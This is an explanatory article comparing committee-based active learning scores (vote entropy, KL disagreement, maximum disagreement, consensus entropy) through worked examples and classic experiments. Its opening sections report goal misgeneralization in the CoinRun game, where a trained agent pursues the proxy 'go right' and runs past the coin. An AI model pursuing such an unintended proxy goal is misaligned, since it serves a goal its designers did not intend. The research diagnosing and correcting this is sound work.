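# Vote entropy, KL disagreement and BALD: choosing which inputs to label

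## Rival hypotheses and what a label can tell

Active learning is a branch of machine learning in which the learner chooses which inputs a person labels, instead of using whatever labelled examples are available. It is useful when unlabelled inputs are plentiful and labels are expensive. One family of methods keeps several candidate models that all fit the existing labels, compares their predictions on new inputs, and asks a person to label an input on which the predictions conflict. Vote entropy, average KL to the consensus, maximum disagreement and BALD (Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement) are four measures of that conflict, and they do not always select the same input.

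Two hypotheses can fit the same data and still conflict. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and is rewarded only for getting past obstacles and collecting a coin at the far right. An agent that learns this game by trial and error never sees a level where it can reach the coin without reaching the right-hand end, or the reverse. "Get the coin" and "go right" predict the same reward every time, so more levels of the same kind cannot provide evidence for one over the other.

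Which input is worth trying depends on which hypotheses remain. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the end wall. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles competently. That result favours "go right" over "get the coin" as a description of what the agent had learned, but it doesn't rule out "go to the wall", which also leads to the end of an ordinary level. So they built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent went through on all 114 occasions when it reached the wall, which fits "go right" and not "go to the wall".

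Those experiments diagnosed the agent, but a designer needs the same kind of input to teach a learner which goal is intended, and such inputs can be scarce. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, formalize this problem and illustrate it with a mouse in a maze where the cheese usually lies in one corner. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal ("go to the corner") is also optimal for the true goal ("go to the cheese"). Such a level gives no training signal against the proxy. They prove that when the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the margin of error in training, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere can still count as approximately optimal.

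A modest number of the right levels can be enough. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which the training coins were spread over the rightmost fifth of the level, and the agent then followed the coin anywhere. Both remedies require someone to have noticed which feature to vary.

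*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) instead used a person's answer to choose between two candidate reward functions. A proprietary algorithm produced both by examining levels with displaced coins, without any reward. One function matched "go right" and the other "get the coin". The person saw a picture of a high-scoring situation for each function and chose the one that showed real success. After further training on the chosen function, the agent collected the coin in 71.7% of test levels, compared with 65.4% for an agent that pursued the average of both functions without the answer, 59.1% for the standard agent, and 55.5% for a policy of random rightward moves. The answer therefore added about six percentage points, in one game and after the algorithm had narrowed the candidates to two.

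### The labelling loop

Most problems involve more than two hypotheses and two pictures, so the learner needs a general way to choose which inputs to label. It starts with a few labelled inputs and a large pool of unlabelled ones. It fits its hypotheses to the labelled inputs, gives every input in the pool a selection score, and sends the highest-scoring one to a person to label. The learner adds that input and its label to the labelled set, updates its hypotheses and scores, and repeats the process until the labelling budget runs out.

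Choosing one input at a time is a shortcut for finding the best whole set of inputs to label. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) point out that finding the best set is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently in general. They cite earlier theoretical results showing that choosing one input at a time can come close to the best possible.

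Sporring (2026), in *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations*, contrasts active learning with machine teaching, where a teacher picks the examples with the learner in mind. When people correct a computer's outline of an organ in a scan, the system may choose the view while the person chooses where to mark, and that choice can itself be evidence. The scores compared here apply to the simpler case where the learner picks the input and the person supplies only the label.

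### Hypotheses, committees and noise

Suppose a person looks at a picture of the coin game and answers the question "Did the agent succeed?" with yes or no. The picture is the input and the answer is the label.

A *hypothesis* is a candidate rule or model that assigns a probability to each possible label for any input. For a picture of the agent touching a coin halfway along a level, the hypothesis "get the coin" might give the label "yes" a probability of 0.9, while "go right" might give it 0.1.

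The *posterior* is the probability of each hypothesis given the labels seen so far. If both hypotheses start at 0.5 and the person answers "yes", Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the probability of that answer under that hypothesis. The products are 0.45 and 0.05, and rescaling them to sum to one gives posterior probabilities of 0.9 for "get the coin" and 0.1 for "go right".

Neither hypothesis gives either answer a probability of 1, because pictures can be unclear and people sometimes press the wrong button. *Label noise* is the randomness in the label that remains even when the true hypothesis is known. If "get the coin" is true, one answer in ten to this picture is still "no". Much of the literature calls this noise aleatoric uncertainty, and calls the ignorance that more data could remove epistemic uncertainty. The two are hard to separate with one label per input,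 so *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) uses datasets in which several people labelled each input, and takes the spread of their answers as a stand-in for the true label probabilities.

Real models usually have far too many hypotheses to list, so the learner compares the predictions of a *committee*, a finite set of hypotheses ideally drawn from the posterior. If the posterior is 0.9 for "get the coin" and 0.1 for "go right", a committee of ten would on average contain nine copies of the first and one of the second. The *consensus* for an input is the average of the members' predicted label distributions. For a second picture like the one above, that committee's consensus probability of "yes" is (9 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1) / 10, or 0.82.

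### Measuring uncertainty in bits

*Entropy* measures how uncertain a probability distribution leaves its outcome. For a distribution $P$ over labels $y$ it is

$$H(P) = -\sum_y P(y)\,\log_2 P(y),$$

and the base-two logarithm makes the unit the bit. A yes-or-no label at even odds has an entropy of 1 bit, at 0.9 against 0.1 it has 0.47 bits, and at 0.99 against 0.01 only 0.08. The same formula applies to a distribution over hypotheses.

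The *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\log_2 \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

The KL divergence from $P$ to $Q$ is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Its value can change when $P$ and $Q$ are swapped. If $P$ gives "yes" a probability of 0.75 and $Q$ gives it 0.5, the divergence is 0.19 bits from $P$ to $Q$ and 0.21 bits from $Q$ to $P$.

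*Mutual information* is the average reduction in the entropy of one quantity from learning another, and it is the same whichever of the two is learned. If two equally probable hypotheses predict opposite labels with certainty, the mutual information between label and hypothesis is 1 bit, since either reveals the other. If both hypotheses give the same label probabilities, the mutual information is zero.

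### Expected information gain

A natural way to value a question is by how much uncertainty about the hypotheses its answer should remove. The learner does not have the answer yet, so it averages over the possible answers. Write $h$ for the hypothesis, $D$ for the labels so far, $x$ for a candidate input and $y$ for its label. The *expected information gain* of $x$ is

$$\mathrm{EIG}(x) = H[h \mid D] - \sum_y p(y \mid x, D)\; H[h \mid D, x, y],$$

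the current entropy over hypotheses minus the entropy expected after one more label. This is the mutual information of label and hypothesis.

Both hypotheses start at 0.5, so the entropy over them is 1 bit. If the person labels the picture of the coin halfway along the level, a "yes" moves the posterior to 0.9 and 0.1, and a "no" moves it to 0.1 and 0.9. Either answer leaves 0.47 bits, so the expected gain is 0.53 bits. In a picture from an ordinary training level, the agent is touching a coin at the right-hand wall, and both hypotheses give "yes" a probability of 0.9. Neither answer would change the posterior, so the gain is zero.

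The expected gain is an average over the possible answers. It is never negative, although a single answer can leave the learner less certain than before. Suppose the first answer was "yes" and the learner sends a second picture of the same kind. Another "yes", which has a probability of 0.82, would reduce the entropy from 0.47 bits to 0.10. A "no" would put the hypotheses back at even odds and raise the entropy to 1 bit. The second picture therefore has an expected gain of 0.21 bits. The two pictures together have an expected gain of 0.74 bits, the sum of their separate gains. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, show that in general the gains from successive steps add up to the gain from the whole sequence, provided that the learner updates every part of its model at each step.

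The idea long predates its use in machine learning. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, applied Claude Shannon's measure of information, devised for communication, to the choice of experiments. He had in mind cases where the purpose is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". MacKay (1992), in *Information-Based Objective Functions for Active Data Selection*, extended the approach to learners that select their own data. He derived three criteria, each from a different answer to what the learner should gain information about.

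Lindley did not start from decision theory, as *Optimal experimental design* (2024) notes, but José Bernardo gave a decision-theoretic justification for expected information gain in 1979. Suppose a forecaster must state a probability for every hypothesis and is scored by the logarithm of the probability given to the true one. The expected improvement in that score from seeing a label equals the expected information gain. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) starts from this quantity and describes it as widely adopted in the field.

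The measure assumes that the true hypothesis is among those under consideration, a weakness MacKay himself pointed out. If the designer of the coin game cared only that the character survived, labels would still push the posterior towards "get the coin" or "go right", and the entropy could fall nearly to zero while the learner settled on a wrong goal. Rainforth and colleagues consider some dependence on the model unavoidable, because the learner is reasoning about data it has not yet gathered. They add that heuristics can do better in practice when nobody can build an accurate model, which is one reason to take the simpler committee scores seriously.

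### Four inputs

The scores differ even in a small example. Suppose four hypotheses are equally probable, so the entropy over them is 2 bits. A single yes-or-no label can remove at most 1 bit on average. The table gives the probability of "yes" under each hypothesis for each of the four inputs in the pool.

| Input | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Hypothesis 3 | Hypothesis 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
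| A (clear split) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| B (all undecided) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C (slight split) | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| D (one dissenter) | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

On input A, the hypotheses split two against two, and each makes a confident prediction. Input C splits them the same way, but their probabilities barely differ. On input B, you could not predict the label better than chance, even if you knew the true hypothesis. On input D, hypothesis 1 disagrees with the other three, so "no" is the likely answer. The consensus probability of "yes" is 0.5 for A, B and C and 0.275 for D, so a learner that chooses inputs using only the average prediction cannot tell A, B and C apart.

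## Vote entropy

A learner can count how many hypotheses favour each label instead of relying only on their average prediction. This idea entered active learning in 1992. The setting was simpler than the coin game because the labels had no noise and every hypothesis predicted each label with certainty.

### Query by committee

In that setting, each label eliminates every hypothesis that predicted a different label. The remaining hypotheses make up the *version space*. If hypotheses with a share $F$ of the remaining probability predict "yes" for an input and the rest predict "no", the expected information gain from its label is the entropy of a yes-or-no label with probabilities $F$ and $1-F$. The most informative inputs split the version space evenly, and their labels yield 1 bit. For most models nobody can calculate $F$, because the version space has a complicated shape and training finds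 only one point in it.

Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992), in *Query by Committee*, proposed estimating the split from a sample. Their algorithm draws a committee of an even number of hypotheses at random from the version space and looks for an input that half of the committee labels one way and half the other. After a person labels that input, the learner draws a new committee from the smaller version space and searches again. An even vote comes closer to an even split of the version space as the committee gets larger.

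Their first test case was the high-low game. A number between 0 and 1 is hidden, and each input is another number in that range, labelled "above" or "below" depending on which side of the hidden number it falls. After a few labels, the hidden number must lie between the largest input labelled "below" and the smallest labelled "above". This interval is the version space, and labelling its midpoint halves it. Random inputs become less and less useful as the interval shrinks, because more of them fall outside it, where the label can already be inferred.

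Suppose the learner makes predictions with a hypothesis drawn at random from the interval. Its error rate is one third of the interval's length, which is the average distance between two random points in the interval. After ten midpoint inputs, the interval is 1/1024 long and the error rate is about 0.03%. After ten random inputs, the interval's length averages 1/6 and the error rate is about 5.6%. Each further midpoint halves the error, but random inputs reduce it only in inverse proportion to their number.

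Seung and colleagues found the same contrast for the perceptron, a classifier that adds up weighted features and predicts "yes" if the total is positive. They used approximate methods from statistical physics and checked the results with simulations. The error eventually fell in inverse proportion to the number of labels when inputs were random, but exponentially when a committee chose them. Until the labels outnumbered the perceptron's weights, a two-member committee did little better than random inputs. As the learner improved, the committee members agreed more often, so the time needed to find a disagreement grew in inverse proportion to the error.

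### The two-member filter

In *Information, prediction, and query by committee*, Freund, Seung and colleagues (1992) looked for general conditions under which the error falls exponentially. They studied a committee of two, the smallest possible. The learner takes the next unlabelled input from a random stream and draws two hypotheses from the version space. If the two predict different labels, a person labels the input. Otherwise the learner discards it.

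Two random hypotheses disagree with probability $2F(1-F)$, so the filter accepts evenly split inputs most often, without calculating $F$. It accepts half of the inputs that divide the version space evenly, and a label for one of those yields 1 bit. When the split is 90 to 10, it accepts 18%, and a label yields 0.47 bits. In the high-low game, labels for the accepted inputs yield 0.84 bits on average, so about twelve of them provide as much information as ten midpoints.

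Searching for the input with the highest information gain can fail, as Freund and colleagues show with a counterexample. Suppose the learner plays two high-low games at once, each with its own hidden number, and future inputs are equally likely to come from either game. Labeling the midpoint of either interval yields 1 bit, the maximum. A learner that always chose the midpoint in the first game would get the maximum gain from every label but learn nothing about the second game, so its overall error could never fall below one sixth. The filter avoids this problem because half of the inputs in the stream come from the second game, where the two hypotheses keep disagreeing until the learner gets some labels.

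The full theorem appeared five years later, when Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997), in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*, proved that the filter works whenever its questions stay informative. The theorem has two main conditions. The hypotheses must have a finite VC dimension $d$, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that they can label in every possible combination. The expected information gain of the next accepted input must also stay above some fixed $g > 0$, whatever the earlier inputs and labels were. For any target error $\varepsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$, the filter then reaches an error below $\varepsilon$ with probability greater than $1-\delta$, using fewer than

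$$n_0 = \frac{10(d+1)}{g}\,\ln\frac{4m_0}{\delta}$$

labels. Here $m_0$ is a limit on the number of unlabelled inputs that the learner examines, and it grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon$. Since $n_0$ depends on the logarithm of $m_0$, each tenfold cut in the error adds a roughly constant number of labels.

The constants make the formula overestimate how many labels are needed. In the high-low game, where $d$ is 1 and $g$ is about 0.84, the formula gives about 490 labels for an error of 1% with 95% confidence, and about 550 for an error of 0.1%. Choosing midpoint inputs would take six and nine labels, respectively. The theorem is therefore useful for showing how the number of labels grows, but is a poor guide to how many to collect.

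The proof compares the information from labelling the whole stream with the information from labelling only the accepted inputs. If a person labelled every input in the stream, the total information would grow only with the logarithm of the number of inputs, because later labels become predictable. The accepted inputs yield at least $g$ bits each on average, so their total grows at least linearly with the number accepted. This total cannot exceed the total for the whole stream, so the gaps between accepted inputs must grow exponentially. Long gaps mean that two hypotheses drawn at random from the version space rarely disagree. From the learner's point of view, the true hypothesis is also a random draw from the version space, so a random hypothesis rarely disagrees with the truth.

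That last step requires the true hypothesis to be among the candidates, to come from a prior the learner knows, and to produce labels without noise. The prior matters least, since Freund and colleagues show that if the assumed prior never understates the true probabilities by more than a constant factor, the learner must examine more unlabelled inputs but needs only a few extra labels. They left noisy labels as an open problem. Sollich (1995), in *Asking Intelligent Questions*, found that when no candidate matches the true rule, selecting inputs can lead to "self-confirming hypotheses far from the truth", and the learner may fail to find the best available approximation even with unlimited labels.

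The condition on $g$ is also hard to check. Freund and colleagues proved a lower bound of 0.672 bits on the gain, in any number of dimensions, for a family of geometric problems in which the version space is convex and each input cuts it with a plane. They extended the result, with a weaker bound, to perceptrons whose prior and inputs are close to uniform, provided that labels for some randomly chosen inputs have first narrowed the candidates. In other problems the gain can come close to zero. They give the example of a version space made of two distant clusters, one of them very improbable, where most of the accepted inputs only separate the two clusters.

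Drawing a random hypothesis from the version space can also take a lot of computation. In *Query by Committee Made Real*, Gilad-Bachrach, Navot and Tishby (2005) treat this as the computationally demanding step in the method, and reduce the computation by projecting the problem into fewer dimensions and taking a random walk there.

### Counting votes when labels are noisy

When labels are noisy, a single label rarely rules out a hypothesis completely, so the learner has no version space to sample. Dagan and Engelson (1995), in *Committee-Based Sampling for Training Probabilistic Classifiers*, drew the committee from the posterior instead. Each member votes for the label to which it gives the highest probability. If $V(y,x)$ of the $k$ members vote for label $y$ on input $x$, the *vote entropy* is

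$$\mathrm{VE}(x) = -\sum_y \frac{V(y,x)}{k}\,\log_2\frac{V(y,x)}{k}.$$

The score is zero when the vote is unanimous and highest when the votes are spread as evenly as possible. If every hypothesis is certain of its predictions, the vote shares approach $F$ and $1-F$ as the committee grows, and vote entropy approaches the expected information gain.

The maximum vote entropy depends on the number of members and the number of labels, so it helps to put the score on a fixed scale. *Minimizing Manual Annotation Cost In Supervised Training From Corpora* (Engelson and Dagan, 1996) divides the entropy by $\log k$, where $k$ is the number of members. *Committee-Based Sample Selection For Probabilistic Classifiers* (Argamon-Engelson and Dagan, 1999), a longer paper by the same two researchers, divides it by the logarithm of $k$ or of the number of labels, whichever is smaller. When five members vote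 "yes" or "no", the closest possible vote is three to two, which has an entropy of 0.97 bits. The first method turns this into 0.42, and the second leaves it at 0.97.

Neither method changes which input in a pool scores highest, as long as the committee size and the set of labels stay the same. The scale matters when inputs arrive one at a time and the learner has to decide whether to have each one labelled. It can accept every input whose score exceeds a threshold, or accept inputs at random with a probability proportional to the score, as Dagan and Engelson did in 1995. With two members the normalised score is either 0 or 1, and accepting every input that scores 1 is the same as using the two-member filter.

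A simpler measure is the *variation ratio*, which is one minus the winning label's share of the votes. The Python library scikit-activeml offers both measures in its *QueryByCommittee* tool. With two labels, both scores rise as the vote gets closer, so they rank inputs the same way, but with three labels their rankings can differ. If ten members split five, five and zero, the vote entropy is 1 bit and the variation ratio is 0.5. If they split six, two and two, the vote entropy rises to 1.37 bits while the variation ratio falls to 0.4.

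For the four inputs introduced earlier, treat the four equally probable hypotheses as a committee of four.

| Input | Votes for "yes" | Votes for "no" | Vote entropy (bits) | Variation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (clear split) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B (all undecided) | depends on ties | depends on ties | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 |
| C (slight split) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| D (one dissenter) | 1 | 3 | 0.811 | 0.25 |

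On input B, every member gives both labels a probability of 0.5, so its vote depends on how the program breaks ties. If the program always chooses the first label, the vote is unanimous and B scores zero. If it breaks each member's tie at random with equal odds, B scores 0.78 bits on average and matches A's score three times in eight, even though B's label can give no information about the hypotheses.

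Inputs A and C both score 1 bit however the program handles ties, but a label for A is much more useful. A "yes" for A raises the combined probability of hypotheses 1 and 2 from 0.5 to 0.95, while a "yes" for C raises it only to 0.55. If the learner could have C labelled repeatedly, with independent noise each time, one answer would have to outnumber the other by 15 before either pair of hypotheses reached 0.95. That would take about 136 labels on average. Vote entropy doesn't reflect this difference because it counts a probability of 0.55 as a full vote. This also makes the score unreliable on noisy inputs.

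### Coloured coins

Argamon-Engelson and Dagan use the example of a machine that flips coins of many colours to explain how they sample a committee. Each colour has its own fixed probability of heads. The machine shows the colour of the next coin, and the learner can pay to see how it lands. The learner aims to predict each flip as accurately as possible, so it must work out whether heads or tails is more likely for each colour.

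Suppose the learner has seen $N$ flips of one colour and $n$ of them were heads. With a uniform prior, the posterior for the probability of heads is a beta distribution, concentrated around $n/N$ and narrower as $N$ grows. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan approximated it with a normal distribution cut off at 0 and 1, with mean $\mu = n/N$ and variance $\mu(1-\mu)/N$. They gave each committee member its own random draw for every colour. To make the members differ more or less, they could multiply the variance by a number they called the temperature.

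After six heads in ten flips, the standard deviation is 0.15, and about a quarter of the members would receive a probability below 0.5 and vote "tails". After 600 heads in 1,000 flips, the standard deviation is 0.015, and practically all members would vote "heads". The proportion of heads is the same in both cases, but the committee disagrees only while there is too little evidence to tell whether the probability of heads is above or below 0.5.

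They then compared vote entropy with the average entropy of the members' own predictions, using a committee of four and three colours.

| Colour | Members' probabilities of heads | Vote entropy | Average member entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.55, 0.55, 0.60, 0.60 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Blue | 0.45, 0.45, 0.55, 0.55 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Green | 0.48, 0.75, 0.85, 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.68 |

Both scores rank blue first, but they rank red and green in opposite orders. Every member gives red a probability of heads close to 0.5, so red has a high average entropy. But they all vote "heads", so more red flips are unlikely to change the prediction. For green, one member's probability is on the other side of 0.5 from the rest, and another green flip could help show whether that member is right.

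Blue has the same probabilities as input C, whose vote entropy seemed too high. Whether it is too high depends on the learner's purpose. Moving the prediction for blue to the right side of 0.5 would raise its accuracy from 45% to 55%, which matters if the learner will see many blue coins. But a single blue flip is very weak evidence about which side is right.

In simulations with 50 and 100 colours, Argamon-Engelson and Dagan found that the two-member filter needed labels for fewer flips than a learner that requested every label, and the difference grew with the accuracy required. The share of flips the filter accepted fell exponentially as learning went on. The theory predicts this pattern for noiseless labels, although the labels here were noisy. The results are averages over only four random machines of each size.

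### Tagging parts of speech

Argamon-Engelson and Dagan's larger experiment used a practical task, marking each word in English text with its part of speech. A word such as "hand" can be tagged as a noun or a verb, depending on the context. The model was a hidden Markov model, which combines the probability that a given word takes each tag with the probability that one tag follows another. They sampled these probabilities for each committee member much as they had sampled the coin probabilities. They divided the text into stretches at words with only one possible tag, and scored each stretch by the average vote entropy of its words.

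The learner started with 1,000 tagged words and then went through a corpus of a million words, choosing which stretches to have tagged. The researchers measured its accuracy only on the ambiguous words in a separate 20,000-word test set. A learner that used all the text in sequence needed labels for 98,000 ambiguous words to reach 92.6% accuracy. The selective learners needed between 18,000 and 25,000, roughly a quarter as many or fewer.

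The choice of selection rule made little difference. The researchers tried a threshold, random acceptance, and choosing the best few from a batch, each with five committee members and a temperature of 50, the best settings they found by hand. The two-member filter did about as well with nothing to tune, and it seemed to need slightly fewer words to choose from. Freund and colleagues had also concluded that larger committees help only slightly in the noiseless case.

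Vote entropy was also a good indicator of mistakes. After some training, the average normalised score was 0.25 for words the model tagged correctly and 0.66 for words it tagged incorrectly. Selection also made the model smaller. At 92% accuracy, the two-member learner had stored counts for 6,200 combinations of word and tag, compared with 15,800 for the learner that used all the text.

All the selective learners in this experiment measured disagreement by votes, so it shows that choosing text this way beats taking text as it comes, but not whether another score would have done better. The benefit also did not extend to every task. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan report that when McCallum and Nigam used vote entropy to select documents from a stream for text classification in 1998, it did worse than training on all the documents. They suspected that most documents in such a collection are unusual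 in some way, and that the learner therefore used its labels on documents that were little help in classifying the rest.

### The case for hard votes

Argamon-Engelson and Dagan chose to count votes even though this discards most of what each member predicts. They argue that a label is worth obtaining when it improves an estimate that is uncertain, affects many future inputs, and would alter a classification if it changed. A member's vote changes only when its predicted label does. If its probability for "yes" rises from 0.6 to 0.9, it still votes "yes", but a rise from 0.45 to 0.55 changes its vote from "no" to "yes".

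Engelson and Dagan give the example of a label whose probability is accurately known to be 0.51. Predicting that label will be wrong 49% of the time, but more labeled data won't improve the prediction. A score based on a single model's uncertainty would keep selecting such inputs for labeling. A committee drawn from a well-informed posterior would vote almost unanimously on them, so vote entropy would be low and they would not be selected.

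The argument holds for a learner that will use only the most probable label. It is weaker when the aim is to find out which hypothesis is true, as in the coin game. Suppose two equally probable hypotheses give "yes" probabilities of 0.95 and 0.55. Both vote "yes", so the vote entropy is zero and the input goes to the bottom of the list. But if a person labelled it "no", the probability of the second hypothesis would rise from 0.5 to 0.9. A score has to compare the members' probabilities, not just their votes, to find such inputs.

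## KL to the consensus and maximum disagreement

*Average KL to the consensus* measures how far apart the members' predictions are, even when their votes agree. For the two hypotheses that give "yes" probabilities of 0.95 and 0.55, the consensus probability is 0.75. The first prediction's KL divergence from the consensus is 0.21 bits and the second's is 0.14 bits, so the input's score is the average, 0.17 bits.

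For a committee of $k$ members, write $P_m(y \mid x)$ for the probability that member $m$ gives to label $y$, and $\bar P$ for the consensus. The score is

$$\mathrm{AvgKL}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{m=1}^{k} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_m \,\|\, \bar P\big), \qquad \bar P(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{m=1}^{k} P_m(y \mid x).$$

The KL disagreement is zero only when all the members predict the same distribution. When every member is certain of its label, the KL disagreement equals the vote entropy. A member whose label received a share $s$ of the votes then has a KL divergence of $-\log_2 s$ bits from the consensus, and averaging these divergences over the members gives the vote entropy.

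For input A, the clear split, the average KL is 0.714 bits. For C, where the same two pairs barely differ, it is only 0.007 bits, although both inputs have a vote entropy of 1 bit. For D, the dissenter is 1.506 bits from the consensus and each of the other three members is 0.247 bits from it, so the average is 0.562 bits. Average KL therefore ranks D far above C, the reverse of their order under vote entropy.

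### Sorting newsgroup posts

*Employing EM and Pool-Based Active Learning for Text Classification* (McCallum and Nigam, 1998) used this score to choose documents for labelling. *Using Unlabeled Data to Improve Text Classification* (Nigam, 2001) describes the method in full and explains that it replaces vote entropy because vote entropy ignores how confident the members are.

The task was to sort posts from five Usenet newsgroups on similar computing topics, such as PC hardware and Mac hardware. The classifier was naive Bayes, which treats a document as words drawn independently from the word frequencies of its class. Nigam made each committee member by drawing new word frequencies for each class from a Dirichlet distribution, which narrows around the observed frequencies as labelled documents accumulate. Three members were enough, since committee size had little effect in early tests.

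A document can divide the committee simply because it is odd, and its label may then say little about other documents. McCallum and Nigam therefore multiplied the disagreement score by a measure of how typical the document is. For documents $d_i$ and $d_h$, the similarity is

$$Y(d_i, d_h) = \exp\Big(-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(W \mid d_h) \,\|\, \lambda P(W \mid d_i) + (1-\lambda)P(W)\big)\Big),$$

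where $P(W \mid d)$ is the distribution of words in document $d$ and $P(W)$ is the distribution in the whole collection. Mixing in $P(W)$ keeps the divergence finite when $d_h$ contains a word that $d_i$ lacks. The density of $d_i$ is the geometric mean of its similarity to all the documents. Nigam set $\lambda$ to 0.5 and $\beta$ to 3, with little tuning.

The learner began with one labelled post from each newsgroup and requested labels one at a time. The table shows how many labelled posts the learner needed to reach 51% accuracy, averaged over ten runs.

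| Way of choosing posts | Labelled posts needed |
|---|---|
| At random | 59 |
| Disagreement, posts arriving in a stream | 51 |
| Highest disagreement in the pool | 40 |
| Highest disagreement times density | 30 |

The first posts the density-weighted learner chose were usually lists of frequently asked questions, which cover the vocabulary of a whole newsgroup. The weighting also favoured long documents, which is an advantage if a person can label a long post as quickly as a short one.

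McCallum and Nigam combined this with expectation-maximization (EM), in which the classifier repeatedly estimates labels for the unlabelled documents and retrains on all the documents. With EM, accuracy reached 64% after 30 actively chosen labels, compared with 51 randomly chosen ones.

These gains came from searching the whole pool, weighting by density and using the unlabelled posts. Nigam did not compare average KL with vote entropy, and the two might well have chosen similar posts. Roy and McCallum point out in *Toward Optimal Active Learning through Sampling Estimation of Error Reduction* that naive Bayes usually gives its preferred class a probability close to 1. When committee members are that certain, the two scores are nearly equal.

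Roy and McCallum also considered the density weighting inadequate, calling it a "rough heuristic". They replaced it with a direct estimate of how much each label would reduce the classifier's expected error on the rest of the pool. On one pair of newsgroups, the direct method reached 77% accuracy after 16 requests, while the density-weighted committee needed 68. On a harder pair, the figures were 42 and 70. In a third test, on engineering job advertisements, the direct method needed five labels to reach 82% accuracy, while the committee needed 36, no fewer than random choice.

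### Consensus entropy is a different score

*Consensus entropy* is the entropy of the average prediction:

$$\mathrm{CE}(x) = -\sum_y \bar P(y \mid x)\,\log_2 \bar P(y \mid x).$$

Consensus entropy measures how uncertain the committee's average prediction $\bar P$ is, whether the members disagree or are all uncertain in the same way. A single model that predicted $\bar P$ would give every input the same consensus entropy as the committee does. The score is easy to confuse with the ones above. The Python active learning library modAL lists it among its disagreement measures, and the documentation describes the result as the committee's "vote entropy".

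| Input | Vote entropy | Average KL | Consensus entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (clear split) | 1 | 0.714 | 1 |
| B (all undecided) | 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C (slight split) | 1 | 0.007 | 1 |
| D (one dissenter) | 0.811 | 0.562 | 0.849 |

Input B's label cannot help tell the hypotheses apart. B's consensus entropy is still as high as A's and higher than D's, but its average KL, which equals the BALD score for the same committee, is zero.

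The two scores also rank the coloured coins in Argamon-Engelson and Dagan's example differently. Consensus entropy is lowest for green, at 0.80 bits, compared with 1 for blue and 0.98 for red. Average KL is highest for green, at 0.123 bits, compared with 0.007 for blue and 0.002 for red, because the members' predictions vary most for green.

### When one dissenter is enough

An average can bury a single member that disagrees strongly. *Maximum disagreement* keeps only the largest divergence:

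$$\mathrm{MaxKL}(x) = \max_m\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_m \,\|\, \bar P\big).$$

This is the only KL score in modAL, under the name *KL_max_disagreement*. By contrast, average KL is the default in scikit-activeml's *skactiveml.pool.QueryByCommittee*, so a designer who moves from one library to the other and asks for "KL disagreement" can end up with a different rule. (modAL's code also uses natural logarithms, which multiplies every score by 0.69 and leaves the ranking alone.)

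A learner using average KL would have A labelled first, but one using maximum disagreement would start with D. On A, all four members are equally far from the consensus, so the maximum equals the average, 0.714 bits. On D, the maximum is the dissenter's divergence of 1.506 bits.

The gap widens as the committee grows. Suppose one of ten members gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 and the other nine give it 0.05. The average KL falls to 0.30 bits because the dissenter is a smaller share of the committee, but the maximum rises to 2.42 bits because the consensus is further from the dissenter. An even split at the same probabilities scores 0.714 bits under both rules, whatever the committee's size. Since each of the $k$ members contributes $1/k$ of the consensus, no divergence can exceed $\log_2 k$ bits. A dissenter who is certain of one label reaches that limit when all the other members are certain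 of the other label. With a large committee, maximum disagreement therefore tends to choose inputs on which a single member confidently disagrees with the rest.

A designer might want that. Suppose a hospital is training software to mark scans as urgent, and the four hypotheses are interpretations of what its doctors mean by "urgent". Only hypothesis 1 counts a certain faint shadow as urgent. It is probably wrong, but if it is right and nobody asks a doctor about such a scan, the software will miss patients who need attention. Input D is a scan with this shadow. A "yes" from the doctor raises the probability of hypothesis 1 from 0.25 to 0.86, and a "no" lowers it to 0.02. Labelling A would change it to 0.475 or 0.025, so even after a "yes", hypothesis 1 would be about as likely to be wrong as right. On average, D's label gives 0.56 bits of information about whether hypothesis 1 is true and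 A's gives only 0.23, although A is the better input for distinguishing among all four hypotheses.

*Wisdom of the Contexts* (Calikus, Nowaczyk and colleagues, 2021) uses a different selection rule from maximum disagreement, but the rule rests on the same premise, that a lone dissenting member may be worth heeding. The paper deals with finding anomalies in data such as the records of heating systems. Heavy heat use is normal in winter but suspicious in summer. A high flow of hot water is normal when a household uses a lot of heat, but otherwise points to a broken valve. Each committee member judges what is abnormal in a different context, and most contexts are useless. The researchers therefore request labels for likely anomalies that most members miss, because a member that catches one is probably worth keeping. Their complete method, which also weights members by usefulness, outperformed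 existing detectors on 18 datasets.

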